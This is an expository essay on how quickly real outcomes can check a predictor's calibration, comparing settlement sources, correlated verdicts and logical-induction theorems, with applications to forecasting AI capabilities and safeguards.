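# How quickly and how often real outcomes can correct a predictor: forecasts, observations, experiments and model judgments compared

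## What a predictor needs from the process that checks its predictions

A predictor is calibrated when the things it predicts happen about as often as its stated probabilities imply. For example, if a weather service forecasts a 30% chance of rain on a hundred days and it rains on about thirty of them, the service is calibrated at that level. No predictor stays calibrated automatically, whether it is a person, a committee, a statistical formula or a language model. It can become overconfident, or the world can change while its rules of thumb stay the same, and the error is found only when somebody compares the old predictions with what happened.

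Calibration therefore also depends on a process that checks whether predictions were right. Checking a forecast of tomorrow's rain is quick and easy. Checking a claim such as "nobody will get around this AI model's safeguards within a year" is slow, and the people who decide whether to release the model usually cannot wait for the result. Working out how much correction a predictor can get in the time available is largely a matter of counting, but it requires some definitions first.

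### Predictors and settlement sources

A *bounded predictor* has limited computing time and must give probabilities before it can work out or observe the answer. All real predictors are bounded. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates two reasons for uncertainty, using a computer whose program is known. The output may depend on a coin toss that nobody saw, in which case somebody has to look at the coin because more thinking won't help. Or the program may compute whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd, and the predictor has not had time to work it out. The paper deals only with uncertainty about logic and computation, where a slow theorem prover supplies answers over time. Claims about the world have no theorem prover, so they need another source of answers.

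A *settlement source* is whatever process finally declares a prediction right or wrong, and a *verdict* is one such declaration about one prediction. Claims about the world have four main kinds of settlement source:

- Resolved forecasts. Somebody writes a question with a closing date and a rule for deciding the answer, and applies the rule when the date arrives.
- Delayed observations. A measurement or a report comes in after a wait that no question writer chose, such as the thermometer reading five days after a five-day forecast, or the defect that users discover a year after a product went on sale.
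- Controlled experiments. An experimenter brings the outcome about on purpose, changes one condition and holds the others fixed, and so has some say over when the verdict arrives.
- Later model judgments. A *model judge* is a language model asked to say whether a prediction or an answer was right. It is often newer and more capable than the model that made the prediction, and it can answer in seconds.

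These categories overlap. For instance, a forecasting question can resolve on the result of an experiment. The important difference is that forecasts, observations and experiments can all yield *ground-truth labels*, which are taken from the actual outcome, while a model judge yields only an estimate of it. Someone has to establish separately how good that estimate is.

### Calibration error and the Brier score

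To put a number on miscalibration, Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*, use a simple sum. For each probability p that the predictor has used, let n(p) be the number of claims that received it and m(p) the number of those that came true. Then

calibration error = the sum, over all values of p, of |m(p) − p × n(p)|.

The sum counts, in units of claims, how far the outcomes strayed from the stated probabilities. (Their own result concerns how slowly a forecaster can make this sum grow against an adversary who picks the outcomes.)

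The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a claim that came true and 0 for one that did not. Lower scores are better, with 0 being perfect, and a predictor that answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25.

Take twenty claims, of which fourteen come true, and three predictors:

| Predictor | Probabilities given | Calibration error | Brier score |
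|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% to all twenty | 0 | 0.21 |
| B | 90% to ten claims, of which nine come true; 50% to the other ten, of which five come true | 0 | 0.17 |
| C | 90% to all twenty | 4 | 0.25 |

A's score is (14 × 0.3² + 6 × 0.7²) / 20 = 0.21. Predictor C expected eighteen true claims and got fourteen. Its overconfidence adds exactly (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04 to A's score, giving C 0.25, the same as if it had said 50% every time. A and B are equally well calibrated, but B has the better score because it could partly tell which claims were more likely to be true.

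A predictor can be well calibrated while knowing almost nothing about individual cases. Calibration still matters a good deal to anyone who has to act on the predicted probability. A decision-maker who would accept a 10% risk but not a 30% one needs cases rated "90% safe" to turn out safe about 90% of the time, and the cases C rates that way do not.

### Five measures of a settlement source

Five properties determine how much good a settlement source can do a predictor:

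- *Delay* is the time from making a prediction to receiving its verdict.
- *Density* is the number of verdicts that arrive per unit of time.
- *Independence* is the extent to which each verdict adds information that the others do not already carry.
- *Error rate* is the share of verdicts that are wrong.
- *Resemblance* is how closely the settled questions match the questions on which a decision turns.

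Delay and density are easy to run together, although a source can do well on one and badly on the other. A forecasting tournament that resolves 500 questions on a single day each December has a high density, averaged over the year, and a delay of up to twelve months. A five-day temperature forecast for one town has a short delay and yields one verdict a day. If predictions go out at a steady rate, nothing comes back until the delay has passed, and verdicts then arrive at the rate set by the density. Collecting n verdicts from a standing start therefore takes roughly

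delay + n / density.

How large n has to be depends on what one wants to find out.

### How many verdicts are enough

Predictor A's spotless record is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose that claims to which a predictor assigns a 70% probability come true with frequency f. In a sample of n independent verdicts, the observed share of true claims has a mean of f and a standard deviation of √(f(1 − f)/n), and it falls within 1.96 standard deviations of f in about 95% of samples. With f = 0.7 and n = 20, that margin is 20 percentage points on either side. A predictor with a true frequency of 70% would average 14 true claims out of 20, but one with a true frequency of 55% or 85% could easily produce the same result.

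To place the true frequency within 5 points at 95% confidence, set 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / n) equal to 0.05 and solve for n:

n = 1.96² × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.05² ≈ 323.

The number of verdicts needed is inversely proportional to the square of the margin. A margin of 10 points needs only 81 verdicts, while a margin of 2 points needs 2,017. The original number also covers just one probability level. A predictor that uses all nine levels from 10% to 90% in steps of ten needs between 139 verdicts (at the two ends) and 385 (in the middle) per level, or about 2,500 in total.

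Safety claims tend to be assigned high probabilities, where a 5-point margin of error is too wide to be useful. If a developer says a safeguard has a 95% chance of holding and the true figure is 90%, the risk of failure is twice what the developer stated. Estimating a 95% rate to within one point, with 95% confidence, takes 1.96² × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.01², or about 1,825 independent verdicts.

Catching a bad predictor doesn't always require this much precision. Predictor C gave 90% to twenty claims, and fourteen came true. If 90% had been the correct figure, a result that poor or worse would occur only about once in ninety attempts. Twenty verdicts are therefore enough to identify C as a bad predictor, even though they establish very little about A. Verdicts are also more informative if one assumes that the errors follow a simple pattern, for example that every probability is too far from 50%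 by the same factor. One can then pool the verdicts from all probability levels to estimate that factor. However, the assumption may be false, most plausibly at the extremes, where there are few failures to check it against.

So a fairly exact reading at one level requires 323, though smaller numbers still give some information. The figure is a useful benchmark mainly because it is finite and concrete. By contrast, the theory of logical induction guarantees calibration only in the long run, and Garrabrant and colleagues concede that their bounds on how soon the good properties appear are poor.

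Checking 323 five-day temperature forecasts for one town at a single probability level would take 328 days (5 + 323), or nearly eleven months, even if the forecaster gave 70% every day and each day's weather were independent of the day before. Successive days' weather is not independent, and neither are successive outcomes from most other sources.

### Verdicts that rise and fall together

Suppose forty forecasting questions ask whether AI systems will exceed various test scores by 31 December. One unexpectedly strong model in November could make the answer to most of them "yes". A forecaster who didn't foresee that model would then get most of the forty wrong because of essentially one mistake.

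The *effective number of verdicts* is the number of independent verdicts that would carry as much information as the correlated ones. If n verdicts fall into groups of size m, with a correlation r between any two verdicts in the same group and none between groups, then

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)r).

The formula comes from the variance of an average. The average of m independent verdicts, each with variance v, has variance v/m. If every pair of verdicts has correlation r, the variance of their sum is mv plus r × v for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing this by m² gives the variance of the average, (v/m) × (1 + (m − 1)r). The factor 1 + (m − 1)r, which survey statisticians call the design effect, is how much the correlation inflates the variance. Dividing the raw count m by this factor gives the equivalent number of independent verdicts.

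For the forty questions in one group with r = 0.5, this gives 40 / (1 + 39 × 0.5) = 40 / 20.5, or about 1.95, so they provide about as much information as two independent questions.

Adding questions to the same group provides almost no more effective verdicts. Eighty questions would provide 1.98, and no number of them could provide more than 1/r, which here is 2. Adding groups helps, because each is a separate occasion on which the forecaster could be right or wrong for unrelated reasons. Reaching 323 effective verdicts with groups like this one would take 166 groups and more than 6,600 questions. With a milder correlation of 0.1, the same forty questions would provide about eight effective verdicts.

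In practice, r is seldom known. Estimating it takes many groups, and the problem is less severe for sources that have many groups. With only two or three, one has to guess r from an understanding of what drives the outcomes, so even a correct count of resolved questions can overstate the evidence by a factor of twenty.

### Wrong verdicts and the wrong questions

Correlation makes a record noisier, whereas mistaken verdicts push it in a particular direction. Suppose that a settlement source gets each verdict wrong with probability e, regardless of the true answer. Claims that come true with frequency f will then appear to come true with frequency

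f(1 − e) + (1 − f)e.

If claims come true 70% of the time (f = 0.7) and the verdicts have a 10% error rate (e = 0.1), the apparent frequency is 66%. A calibrated predictor then looks 4 points overconfident, and if it adjusts to the verdicts, it becomes miscalibrated. Collecting more verdicts does not help, because the measured frequency converges on 66% instead of 70%. The effect is worse in relative terms near the top of the scale. For claims that come true 95% of the time, judged with a 5% error rate, the apparent frequency is 90.5%, and half of the apparent failures are true claims judged false.

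If e is known, one can calculate the true frequency from the apparent one, though this requires more verdicts. Finding e requires ground-truth labels for at least some of the claims. The formula also assumes that mistakes are random. A model judge trained on much the same data as the predictor may make the same mistakes and approve exactly the claims the predictor got wrong. The record will then look better than it should, and no one could detect this from the record alone.

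Resemblance has no formula, and it may be the hardest of the five to satisfy. Questions that settle quickly tend to be about things that are easy to measure, but decisions about AI systems often depend on things that are hard to measure. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) gives one reason to expect a gap, which is that developers sometimes tune their models to do well on benchmarks (standardized tests for AI systems) in ways that carry over unevenly to real applications. Someone who has predicted hundreds of benchmark scores with excellent calibration has therefore shown skill at predicting benchmark scores. Finding out whether that skill extends to predicting harm from a deployed system would take verdicts about deployed systems, which are in short supply.

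### How fast is fast enough

Whether a delay in checking a prediction is long or short depends on the decision that will use the result. For AI systems, a natural yardstick is the *release interval*, the typical time between successive leading models. Once a new model takes the lead, results about the previous one are less relevant to current decisions. If the predictor is itself a language model, its successor may also have replaced it before its predictions are checked, so the correction comes when people are already ceasing to use it.

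Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single capabilities index. In 2026 it measured how long each record holder had stayed at the top. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. That was the first of 17 lead changes through June 2026. After GPT-4, the median tenure was about seven weeks, and the longest was 98 days, for OpenAI's o1.

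The seven-week figure is rough. Epoch AI counts any gain in the estimated score as a change of lead, even when the gain is well within the margin of uncertainty, and it notes that counting only statistically significant gains would lengthen several tenures. It also occasionally re-estimates past scores, which can change which models held the record. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, is just below OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro on the page with the seven-week figure, but is ahead by less than a point in a newer Epoch AI table, as it stood at the start of September 2026.

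In that newer table, the seven gaps between successive records from GPT-5 in August 2025 to Fable 5 range from 23 to 61 days, with a median of 47, so the seven-week figure still holds for the most recent period. Six of the eight record holders in that period came from OpenAI, at intervals of 28 to 65 days, so a single developer can face a new release decision about as often as the lead changes across the industry. Individual gaps can differ widely from the median, and nothing in the table had displaced Fable 5 by the start of September, about twelve weeks after its release.

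If a new model takes the lead after seven weeks, or 49 days, the earlier formula gives the number of verdicts a predictor needs per day. Someone who starts predicting when one model takes the lead and wants 323 independent verdicts before the next one does needs about seven a day if each verdict takes one day to arrive. If the delay is thirty days, verdicts can arrive during only nineteen days, so the predictor needs seventeen a day. If the delay is seven weeks or more, no daily rate is high enough. If the verdicts come in correlated groups, these daily rates must be multiplied by the design effect.

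Some decisions are made within days, such as whether to launch a model whose testing has just turned up a problem. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes a case from April 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which is a way around the model's safeguards that works for requests in general. That was fast enough for a decision taken in days, but the institute had not been able to verify the final configuration when OpenAI, which said it had fixed the problem, released the model. When a decision is due that soon, a predictor must rely on verdicts already in hand, plus whatever an experiment or a model judge can add within hours.

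Other decisions are made between releases, such as how widely to open access to a model after a limited launch, or which safeguards its successor will need. For these, a predictor has time to make new predictions and learn from them if the outcomes arrive within days or at most a few weeks.

Legislation, international agreements and companies' own safety policies take months or longer, so outcomes that arrive slowly can still inform them, but AI keeps changing in the meantime. The International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence for governments, first appeared in January 2025. By October, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, who worked on it, had judged an annual report too slow and issued an interim update. In between, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts, rose from about 5% to about 25%. Bengio and colleagues add that people get used to each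 advance so quickly that it becomes hard to keep "calibrated views of capability growth rates". At the pace of Epoch AI's table, the lead will change hands about seven times before a one-year forecast resolves.

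## A logical inductor and the theorem prover that settles its bets

A theorem prover is an unusually reliable way to settle bets. Its verdicts never contradict one another if its axioms are consistent, and anyone can check its proofs. But it can take a very long time to settle a bet, because even the shortest proof of a simple statement can be astronomically long. Logical induction is therefore a good setting for studying how delay affects calibration, separately from the effects of wrong verdicts and badly chosen questions.

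### Prices, traders and the prover

Garrabrant and colleagues describe the predictor as a market. Every sentence of a formal language, such as "Goldbach's conjecture is true" or "this program outputs 0 on input 7", has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. On day n the market posts a price P_n(φ) for each sentence φ. This price is also the predictor's probability that φ is true, so 75 cents means 75%. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about another program, stating that an opponent in a game will cooperate. A bounded agent could price this sentence while the search for a proof continues.

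The *deductive process* that settles the bets is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences D_1, D_2, D_3, and so on, each including the one before. In the standard example, D_n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) suggests thinking of the process as a theorem prover for some trusted theory.

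A *trader* is a program that receives the date and all prices up to and including that day's, and outputs a list of shares to buy and sell. It must be efficiently computable, which here means that the number of steps it takes on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices, because a sudden switch from buying to selling can leave no price at which the market could settle. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents, and a trader might buy it below 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or above. A continuous trader shifts gradually from buying to selling, so at some price it does neither.

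A trader's holdings on day n, cash and shares together, have a value under each assignment of "true" and "false" to sentences that respects the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything in D_n true. A trader *exploits* the market if these values, over all days and all such assignments, stay above some fixed floor but have no ceiling, so that it makes unlimited gains while risking a limited amount. A market is a *logical inductor* if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

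Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents and a trader buys one share every day. If the proof appears on day t, the trader has risked at most t × 50 cents. From that day on, every remaining truth assignment makes the sentence true, so each new share gains 50 cents. The trader's possible loss is finite and its gains grow without limit, so this market is not a logical inductor.

A trader can also profit without a proof of any sentence it has bought. Suppose the theory proves "φ or ψ" but can prove neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once the prover proves "φ or ψ", at least one of the two holdings pays out in every remaining truth assignment, so together they are worth at least $10. To find this trade, the trader only has to check that the two prices add up to less than $1, without estimating which sentence is true.

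Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Their algorithm combines more and more traders into one large firm, and each day it finds prices at which the firm can make at most a tiny gain. They call the algorithm "ultimately impractical" because it wastes so much computing power. Its value lies in the properties that follow from meeting the logical induction criterion. For instance, the prices become logically consistent in the limit, and the market comes to treat its later prices as more reliable than its current ones.

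### Getting ahead of the prover

A program can output 0, 1 or 2 on every input even though the theory cannot prove that it always does. For any particular n, the sentence "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" takes almost no time to write down, but proving it by running the program may take a very long time.

Theorem 4.2.1, called *provability induction*, covers efficiently computable sequences of sentences φ_1, φ_2, φ_3 and so on. If the sentences are all theorems, then P_n(φ_n), the market's price for the nth sentence on day n, approaches $1 as n grows, however far in the future each proof lies. If they are all disprovable, the price approaches $0.

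The proof sketch asks what a trader could do if this failed. Suppose that, for some fixed ε, the price P_n(φ_n) fell below 1 − ε on infinitely many days. A trader could then follow a simple routine:

1. Wait for a day a on which φ_a costs less than 1 − ε, and buy one share.
2. Wait until the prover has made φ_a true in every remaining assignment, so that the share is worth $1.
3. Return to step 1.

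If the price fell below 1 − ε on infinitely many days, the trader could repeat these rounds forever, earning at least ε each time and never having more than $1 at stake. The criterion forbids such exploitation, so the price can fall below 1 − ε on only finitely many days. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims to start trusting new ones before he could verify them.

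Step 2 shows why the prover is still necessary. If it never reached these sentences, some assignment of truth values would still make each purchased share worthless. A trader that kept buying would face ever larger possible losses, so it would not count as exploiting the market. A trader that waited for each share to pay out before buying another would buy only once. Nothing would then force the prices up. The market can price new sentences accurately before the prover reaches them only because the prover keeps settling old ones.

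The number of payouts can still be tiny. Suppose the proof of the nth sentence arrives on day 10^(n−1). The trader buys φ_2 on day 2 and collects on day 10. It then buys φ_10 and collects on day one billion. Its third purchase, the billionth sentence, pays out on day 10^999,999,999. Garrabrant and colleagues chose this trader to keep the proof simple, and they note that a cleverer one would profit faster, but the theorem sets no limit on how many days may pass before the market's prices reflect the pattern.

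### Many sentences that share one answer

In a sequence of theorems, every answer is "yes". When the answers are mixed, they can be correlated, and Garrabrant and colleagues construct an extreme case. They arrange sentences in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. All the sentences in a cluster state that the same digit of π is even, so they are all true or all false. The Ackermann function sets the digit's position, and it grows so quickly that by the fourth cluster nobody could write the position out in full.

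A predictor that cannot guess the digit should give 50% to every sentence in the cluster. The first k clusters contain (10^k − 1)/9 sentences, and the kth cluster contains 10^(k−1) of them, or just over 90%. So more than 90% of all the sentences so far are true if the latest digit is even, and fewer than 10% are true if it is odd. At the end of every cluster, a predictor that has always said 50% therefore appears to be off by at least 40 percentage points, even though no better answer was available.

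This can happen because the effective number of verdicts can be far smaller than the number of sentences. If verdicts are perfectly correlated within each cluster and independent between clusters, the variance of the overall average is v × (sum of squared cluster sizes) / (total number of sentences)², where v is the variance of a single verdict. The effective number is therefore the square of the total divided by the sum of the squares. With cluster sizes of 1, 10, 100 and so on, it never exceeds 1.23. Eleven such clusters contain about eleven billion sentences, but the average over those sentences is barely more informative than a single verdict. Counting each cluster once gives eleven independent verdicts.

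*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) applies the same pattern to tosses of a fair coin, where the correct probabilities are known. The forecasters predict the first toss once before seeing the result, the second ten times, the third a hundred times, and so on. The loss on each prediction is its squared error, as in the Brier score.

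Researchers in *online learning*, the study of predictors that learn as outcomes come in, usually judge a forecaster by its *regret*, which is its total loss minus that of the best forecaster in some comparison group. They usually aim for the average regret per prediction to fall to zero, so that in the long run the forecaster does about as well as the best of the group.

No forecaster can achieve this aim in the coin game. Suppose the comparison group contains two "gamblers", one that always gives heads 100% and one that always gives it 0%. When a coin is revealed, just over 90% of the N predictions made so far have been about that coin. One of the gamblers got all of those right, so its total loss is below N/10. A forecaster that always says 50% has lost exactly N/4, so its average regret is above 0.15 each time a coin is revealed, however long the game lasts. Other forecasters do no better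 in expectation, because any probability they state for a fair coin they know nothing about has an expected loss of at least 1/4.

A learning method that gives more weight to forecasters with better records will therefore keep switching to whichever gambler has just been lucky. Giving later predictions less weight, so that each coin counts about equally, does not reliably fix this. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor argue that the runs could grow much faster, with the kth coin appearing 10^(10^k) times, and the problem would return. Choosing the weights to suit each environment would amount to telling the predictor the answer in advance.

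They also describe how this might happen without coins. A large physics simulation may contain many copies of one chaotic subsystem, and a forecaster could make the same bold guess about all of them. Forecasting contests have a similar problem, because someone who makes forty confident predictions that all depend on one event may well rank first if that event turns out as they predicted.

### Two guarantees about bias

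Garrabrant and colleagues prove two theorems about whether a logical inductor's prices are too high or too low on average. Both use the quantity

bias(n) = Σ w_i × (P_i(φ_i) − T_i) / Σ w_i,

where both sums run from i = 1 to n. T_i is 1 if the theory proves φ_i and 0 if it disproves it. The weights w_i, each between 0 and 1, determine which predictions count. They must form a *divergent weighting*, meaning that they add up to infinity, so that the test never runs out of predictions. They must also be *generable from the market*, which means that an efficient program can write down each w_i as a continuous function, of a simple algebraic kind, of the prices up to day i. Setting all the weights to 1 tests every prediction. Weights that are positive only when the price is between 75 and 85 cents test calibration in that range.

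*Recurring Unbiasedness (Theorem 4.3.6).* Let φ_1, φ_2, … be an efficiently computable sequence of sentences, each of which the theory either proves or disproves. For every divergent weighting generable from the market, 0 is a limit point of bias(n), so if bias(n) converges, its limit is 0.

Calling 0 a limit point means that bias(n) comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often, though it may move far away in between. In the clusters example, the share of true sentences swings between less than 10% and more than 90%, provided the digits keep changing between odd and even. A constant price of 50 cents then produces a bias that crosses zero on each swing. This satisfies the theorem, but someone who checks the record on an arbitrary day may still find a large bias.

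The stronger theorem uses a *deferral function* f, which maps each whole number n to a larger whole number f(n). Some program must be able to compute f(n) in a number of steps polynomial in f(n).

*Unbiasedness From Feedback (Theorem 4.3.8).* Let the sentences and the weighting be as before. Suppose there is a strictly increasing deferral function f such that w_i is zero unless i is one of the days f(1), f(2), f(3) and so on, and a program can determine whether φ_f(n) is true in O(f(n+1)) steps (at most a constant multiple of f(n+1)). Then bias(n) converges to 0.

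Therefore, the only predictions that count are those made on days f(1), f(2), f(3) and so on, and the answer to each must be computable before the next prediction is due. The theorem does not cover overlapping predictions, where several are made before the first answer is available.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the prices on the chosen days are too low on average, infinitely often, by more than some fixed margin. A trader buys on day f(i), staking a fixed small fraction of its current wealth, and sells on day f(i+1). Because of the spacing, the answer is efficiently computable by then, so provability induction has already pushed the price close to the truth. The trader collects the difference and moves on to the next prediction. Because it stakes only a fraction of its wealth each time, it can never lose more than the $1 it started with, but repeated underpricing makes its wealth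 grow without limit. A logical inductor cannot be exploited in this way, so the supposition is false. A similar argument rules out prices that are too high.

A weighting that meets the condition includes at most one sentence from each cluster. It must also skip a huge number of clusters, because computing the digits soon takes far longer than waiting for the next cluster. The bias does vanish on the widely separated sentences that remain. Garrabrant and colleagues show separately (Theorem 4.4.5) that the market's price for each sentence in the clusters approaches 50 cents if the digits are hard to predict. So the logical inductor ends up with the right probabilities, even though they would look wrong in an ordinary count of its hits and misses.

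### Scoring one settled prediction at a time

The same spacing is the basis of EvOp, the algorithm that Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor propose for the coin game and similar problems. EvOp starts with a list of forecasters, which may be infinite, and each day it copies the prediction of one of them. To decide which, it compares them in pairs:

1. It looks for a question on which the two forecasters' predictions differ by more than a set threshold.
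2. It ignores everything else the two predict until the answer to that question arrives.
3. It adds the difference between their losses to a running score, with a small allowance in favour of the forecaster under examination, and then looks for the next disagreement.

Lower scores are better. EvOp finds each forecaster's worst score against any rival, adjusting for the forecasters' places on the list and for the threshold, and copies the forecaster whose worst score is lowest. Because of the allowance in step 3, a rival that takes a long time to show an advantage has to show a bigger one.

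Each coin in the coin game now counts once, so the always-heads gambler can no longer make up for many bad guesses with one lucky run. The gambler gains 0.25 on the 50% forecaster when the coin lands heads and loses 0.75 when the coin lands tails, so it falls behind by 0.25 per coin on average.

The main theorem applies when the list contains a forecaster that is *Bayes-optimal* on some subsequence of the questions. This means that its predictions there have the lowest expected loss that the available information allows, and that the answers will almost surely arrive eventually. Under these conditions, the difference between EvOp's loss and that forecaster's loss shrinks to zero on the subsequence. The theorem does not apply if the best forecaster on the list is good but not optimal.

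EvOp is slow. Scoring twenty coins in the coin game takes about 10^19 predictions. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor bound the time EvOp takes to settle on the optimal forecaster, given a finite list of forecasters that predict everything and never stop disagreeing. The bound uses a function g, which limits how long an answer can take, and a function h, which limits how long the forecasters can go without a disagreement. For a probability of failure of at most p, the time is proportional to the result of applying g and then h repeatedly, with the number of repetitions proportional to the logarithm of 1/p.

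How weak the bound is depends on how the delays grow. Ten applications of g take 900 days if each adds a constant 90 days, but they go from day 1 to day ten billion if each multiplies the date by ten. If some answers never arrive, as happens with questions about arbitrary programs, g is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. The paper says that even "weak" is an understatement for such bounds. Much better bounds exist for delays with a fixed maximum, such as those of weather forecasts.

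### No computable deadline

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no one formula covering all sentences can tell the user of a logical inductor how long to wait before relying on its prices.

*Proposition 5.5.1.* Take a logical inductor over a theory that can represent computable functions. Suppose that for every theorem φ of the theory and every ε > 0, the price of φ is above 1 − ε on every day after day f(φ, ε). Then no program can compute f.

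To prove this, suppose that some program could. Given any sentence φ, run two searches side by side:

- Search for a proof of φ. If one turns up, answer "provable".
- Search for a whole number b and a day later than f(φ, 1/b) on which φ costs 1 − 1/b or less. If they turn up, answer "not provable".

If φ is provable, the search for a proof eventually succeeds, and the search for a low price cannot, by the definition of f. If φ is not provable, the search for a proof never succeeds, but the search for a low price does, because the price of φ tends to a limit strictly below $1 and so eventually stays below 1 − 1/b for a large enough b. If the price tended to $1 instead, a trader could sell one share after another at prices closer and closer to $1. Its total risk would stay below a fixed amount, while its possible gain if φ is false would grow without limit.

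Together, the two searches would always distinguish provable sentences from unprovable ones, which no program can do for such a theory. If the theory also proves only true statements about the whole numbers, then the sentence "program M halts" is provable exactly when M halts, so the procedure would solve the halting problem, which is also impossible.

The argument depends on f covering every sentence. If f covers only sentences that a program can check within a known time, such as "this program outputs 0 within a million steps", the contradiction disappears, because it is possible to decide which of them are provable. Someone would still have to prove, for a particular logical inductor and class of sentences, that a computable waiting time exists and that it is short. Garrabrant and colleagues expect a trade-off between the computing time spent each day and the speed of convergence, and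 they leave its size as an open problem. The proposition is also only about how the prices of single theorems approach $1, not about how long the average bias over a series of predictions takes to become small.

Forecasting questions can also be of either kind. "Will anyone get around this safeguard by 31 December?" will have a known answer by that date, so it resembles a program with a fixed number of steps. "Will anyone ever get around it?" resembles the halting problem, because it could be settled as "yes" on any day but never as "no". Setting a closing date guarantees an answer but doesn't make it come any sooner.

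### Eighty years of 90-day questions

Both Unbiasedness From Feedback and EvOp count a new prediction only after the answer to the previous one is available. Under this rule, if each question in one series about the world takes 90 days to settle, reaching the earlier target of 323 verdicts for one probability level would take 323 × 90 = 29,070 days, or about 80 years. If each question settled the next day, it would take 323 days.

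This comparison borrows only the spacing from the theorems, which don't specify how many verdicts are enough. The spacing also has a statistical justification. The *error* of a prediction is the difference between the stated probability and the outcome. If a predictor's probability is correct given everything it knows at the time, its average error is zero whatever happened before. When the last verdict is already in, it is part of what the predictor knows, so the last error doesn't help predict the direction of the next one. The two errors are therefore uncorrelated, even if the events are closely linked. But when the predictions overlap, a single surprise can push both errors the same way.

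Collecting 323 verdicts therefore takes eighty years if nothing is assumed about how the outcomes are related. If the errors are known to be independent for some other reason, the predictions can be made without waiting for earlier outcomes. Asking one such question a day would produce 323 verdicts in 90 + 323 = 413 days, and asking all 323 on the same day would take 90 days. Recurring Unbiasedness supports this in the limit, because the share of true answers among independent questions of a similar kind converges, and the bias must then converge to zero.

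Most real cases lie somewhere in between. Suppose a predictor answers its questions in batches and waits for one batch to settle before starting the next. Using the earlier formula for correlated verdicts, the time needed to reach 323 effective verdicts is:

| Questions per batch | Correlation within a batch | Effective verdicts per batch | Batches needed | Time if each batch takes 90 days | Time if each batch takes one day |
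|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1 | 323 | 80 years | 323 days |
| 40 | 0.5 | 1.95 | 166 | 41 years | 166 days |
| 40 | 0.1 | 8.2 | 40 | 10 years | 40 days |
| 40 | 0 | 40 | 9 | 2.2 years | 9 days |
| 323 | 0 | 323 | 1 | 90 days | 1 day |

Asking forty questions at a time instead of one saves only about half the time if the correlation between them is 0.5, but almost nine-tenths if it is 0.1. Anyone who claims the benefit of parallel questions therefore has to argue that the correlation is low. Putting the questions under different headings does not show this, because questions about chip exports, data-centre construction and benchmark scores can all depend on the same government decision. The useful test is whether a single event could make the predictor wrong about many of the answers at once.

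Truly unrelated questions can also hide a predictor's faults. A batch of 323 questions on elections, rainfall and football tests its average calibration across those subjects, so underconfidence about football could offset overconfidence about elections.

Asking many questions in parallel doesn't shorten the delay. A batch of 90-day questions will usually take longer to resolve than the seven weeks or so that a leading AI model stays in the lead.

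### When observations replace proofs

The verdicts in logical induction can be about things other than logic. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the basic sentences could be the bits of a webcam image. The deductive process would then output what the camera recorded, and the market would learn to predict the picture. The framework needs only a set of basic claims, the words "and", "or" and "not", and a process that outputs facts about those claims over time. However, the theorems assume that this process has several properties that observations of the world often lack.

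When the deductive process asserts a sentence, traders holding it gain, even if the sentence is false. If an observer wrongly reports that a safeguard held, the price of "the safeguard held" goes to $1 and stays there. If the process later asserts the negation as a correction, no consistent assignment of "true" and "false" remains with which to value anyone's holdings. No trader can then count as exploiting the market, so any prices satisfy the criterion. Pricing sentences about reports, such as "the observer will report on Monday that the safeguard held", avoids this problem. The market then learns to predict reports, but somebody still has to find out how often the reports are right. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor likewise assume that a revealed answer is correct.

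Both bias theorems require that the theory prove or disprove every sentence in the sequence, so they don't cover missing verdicts. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor allow for answers that never arrive, but their guarantee covers only forecasters whose questions almost surely get answered. If two forecasters on EvOp's list disagree about a question that nobody ever settles, the algorithm waits for that answer forever and never compares the two again. A human organiser would cancel the question and continue. That is harmless if the cancelled questions resemble the rest, but often they don't. Suppose 100 systems each have a 90% chance of running for a year without a serious failure, and ten of them fail. If five of the failures are never discovered and those five systems drop out of the record, the record will show 90 successes out of 95, or about 95%. A predictor that correctly gave 90% would look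 underconfident, and adjusting it to match the record would make it less accurate.

A theorem prover that works through all proofs in order of length eventually reaches every theorem, regardless of who has bet on it. For claims about the world, somebody chooses which questions to ask and which tests to run, and so which verdicts the predictor receives. Some of this selection is harmless, because the weights in the bias theorems may depend on the date and on past prices. The guarantees therefore hold even if the questioner picks the predictions that look most doubtful, provided an efficient program could make the same choice from that information. They fail when the questioner knows more than the predictor. For example, a developer that has already seen internal test results can publish only the questions it expects to come out well, and the predictor's errors on those questions will all be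 in the same direction.

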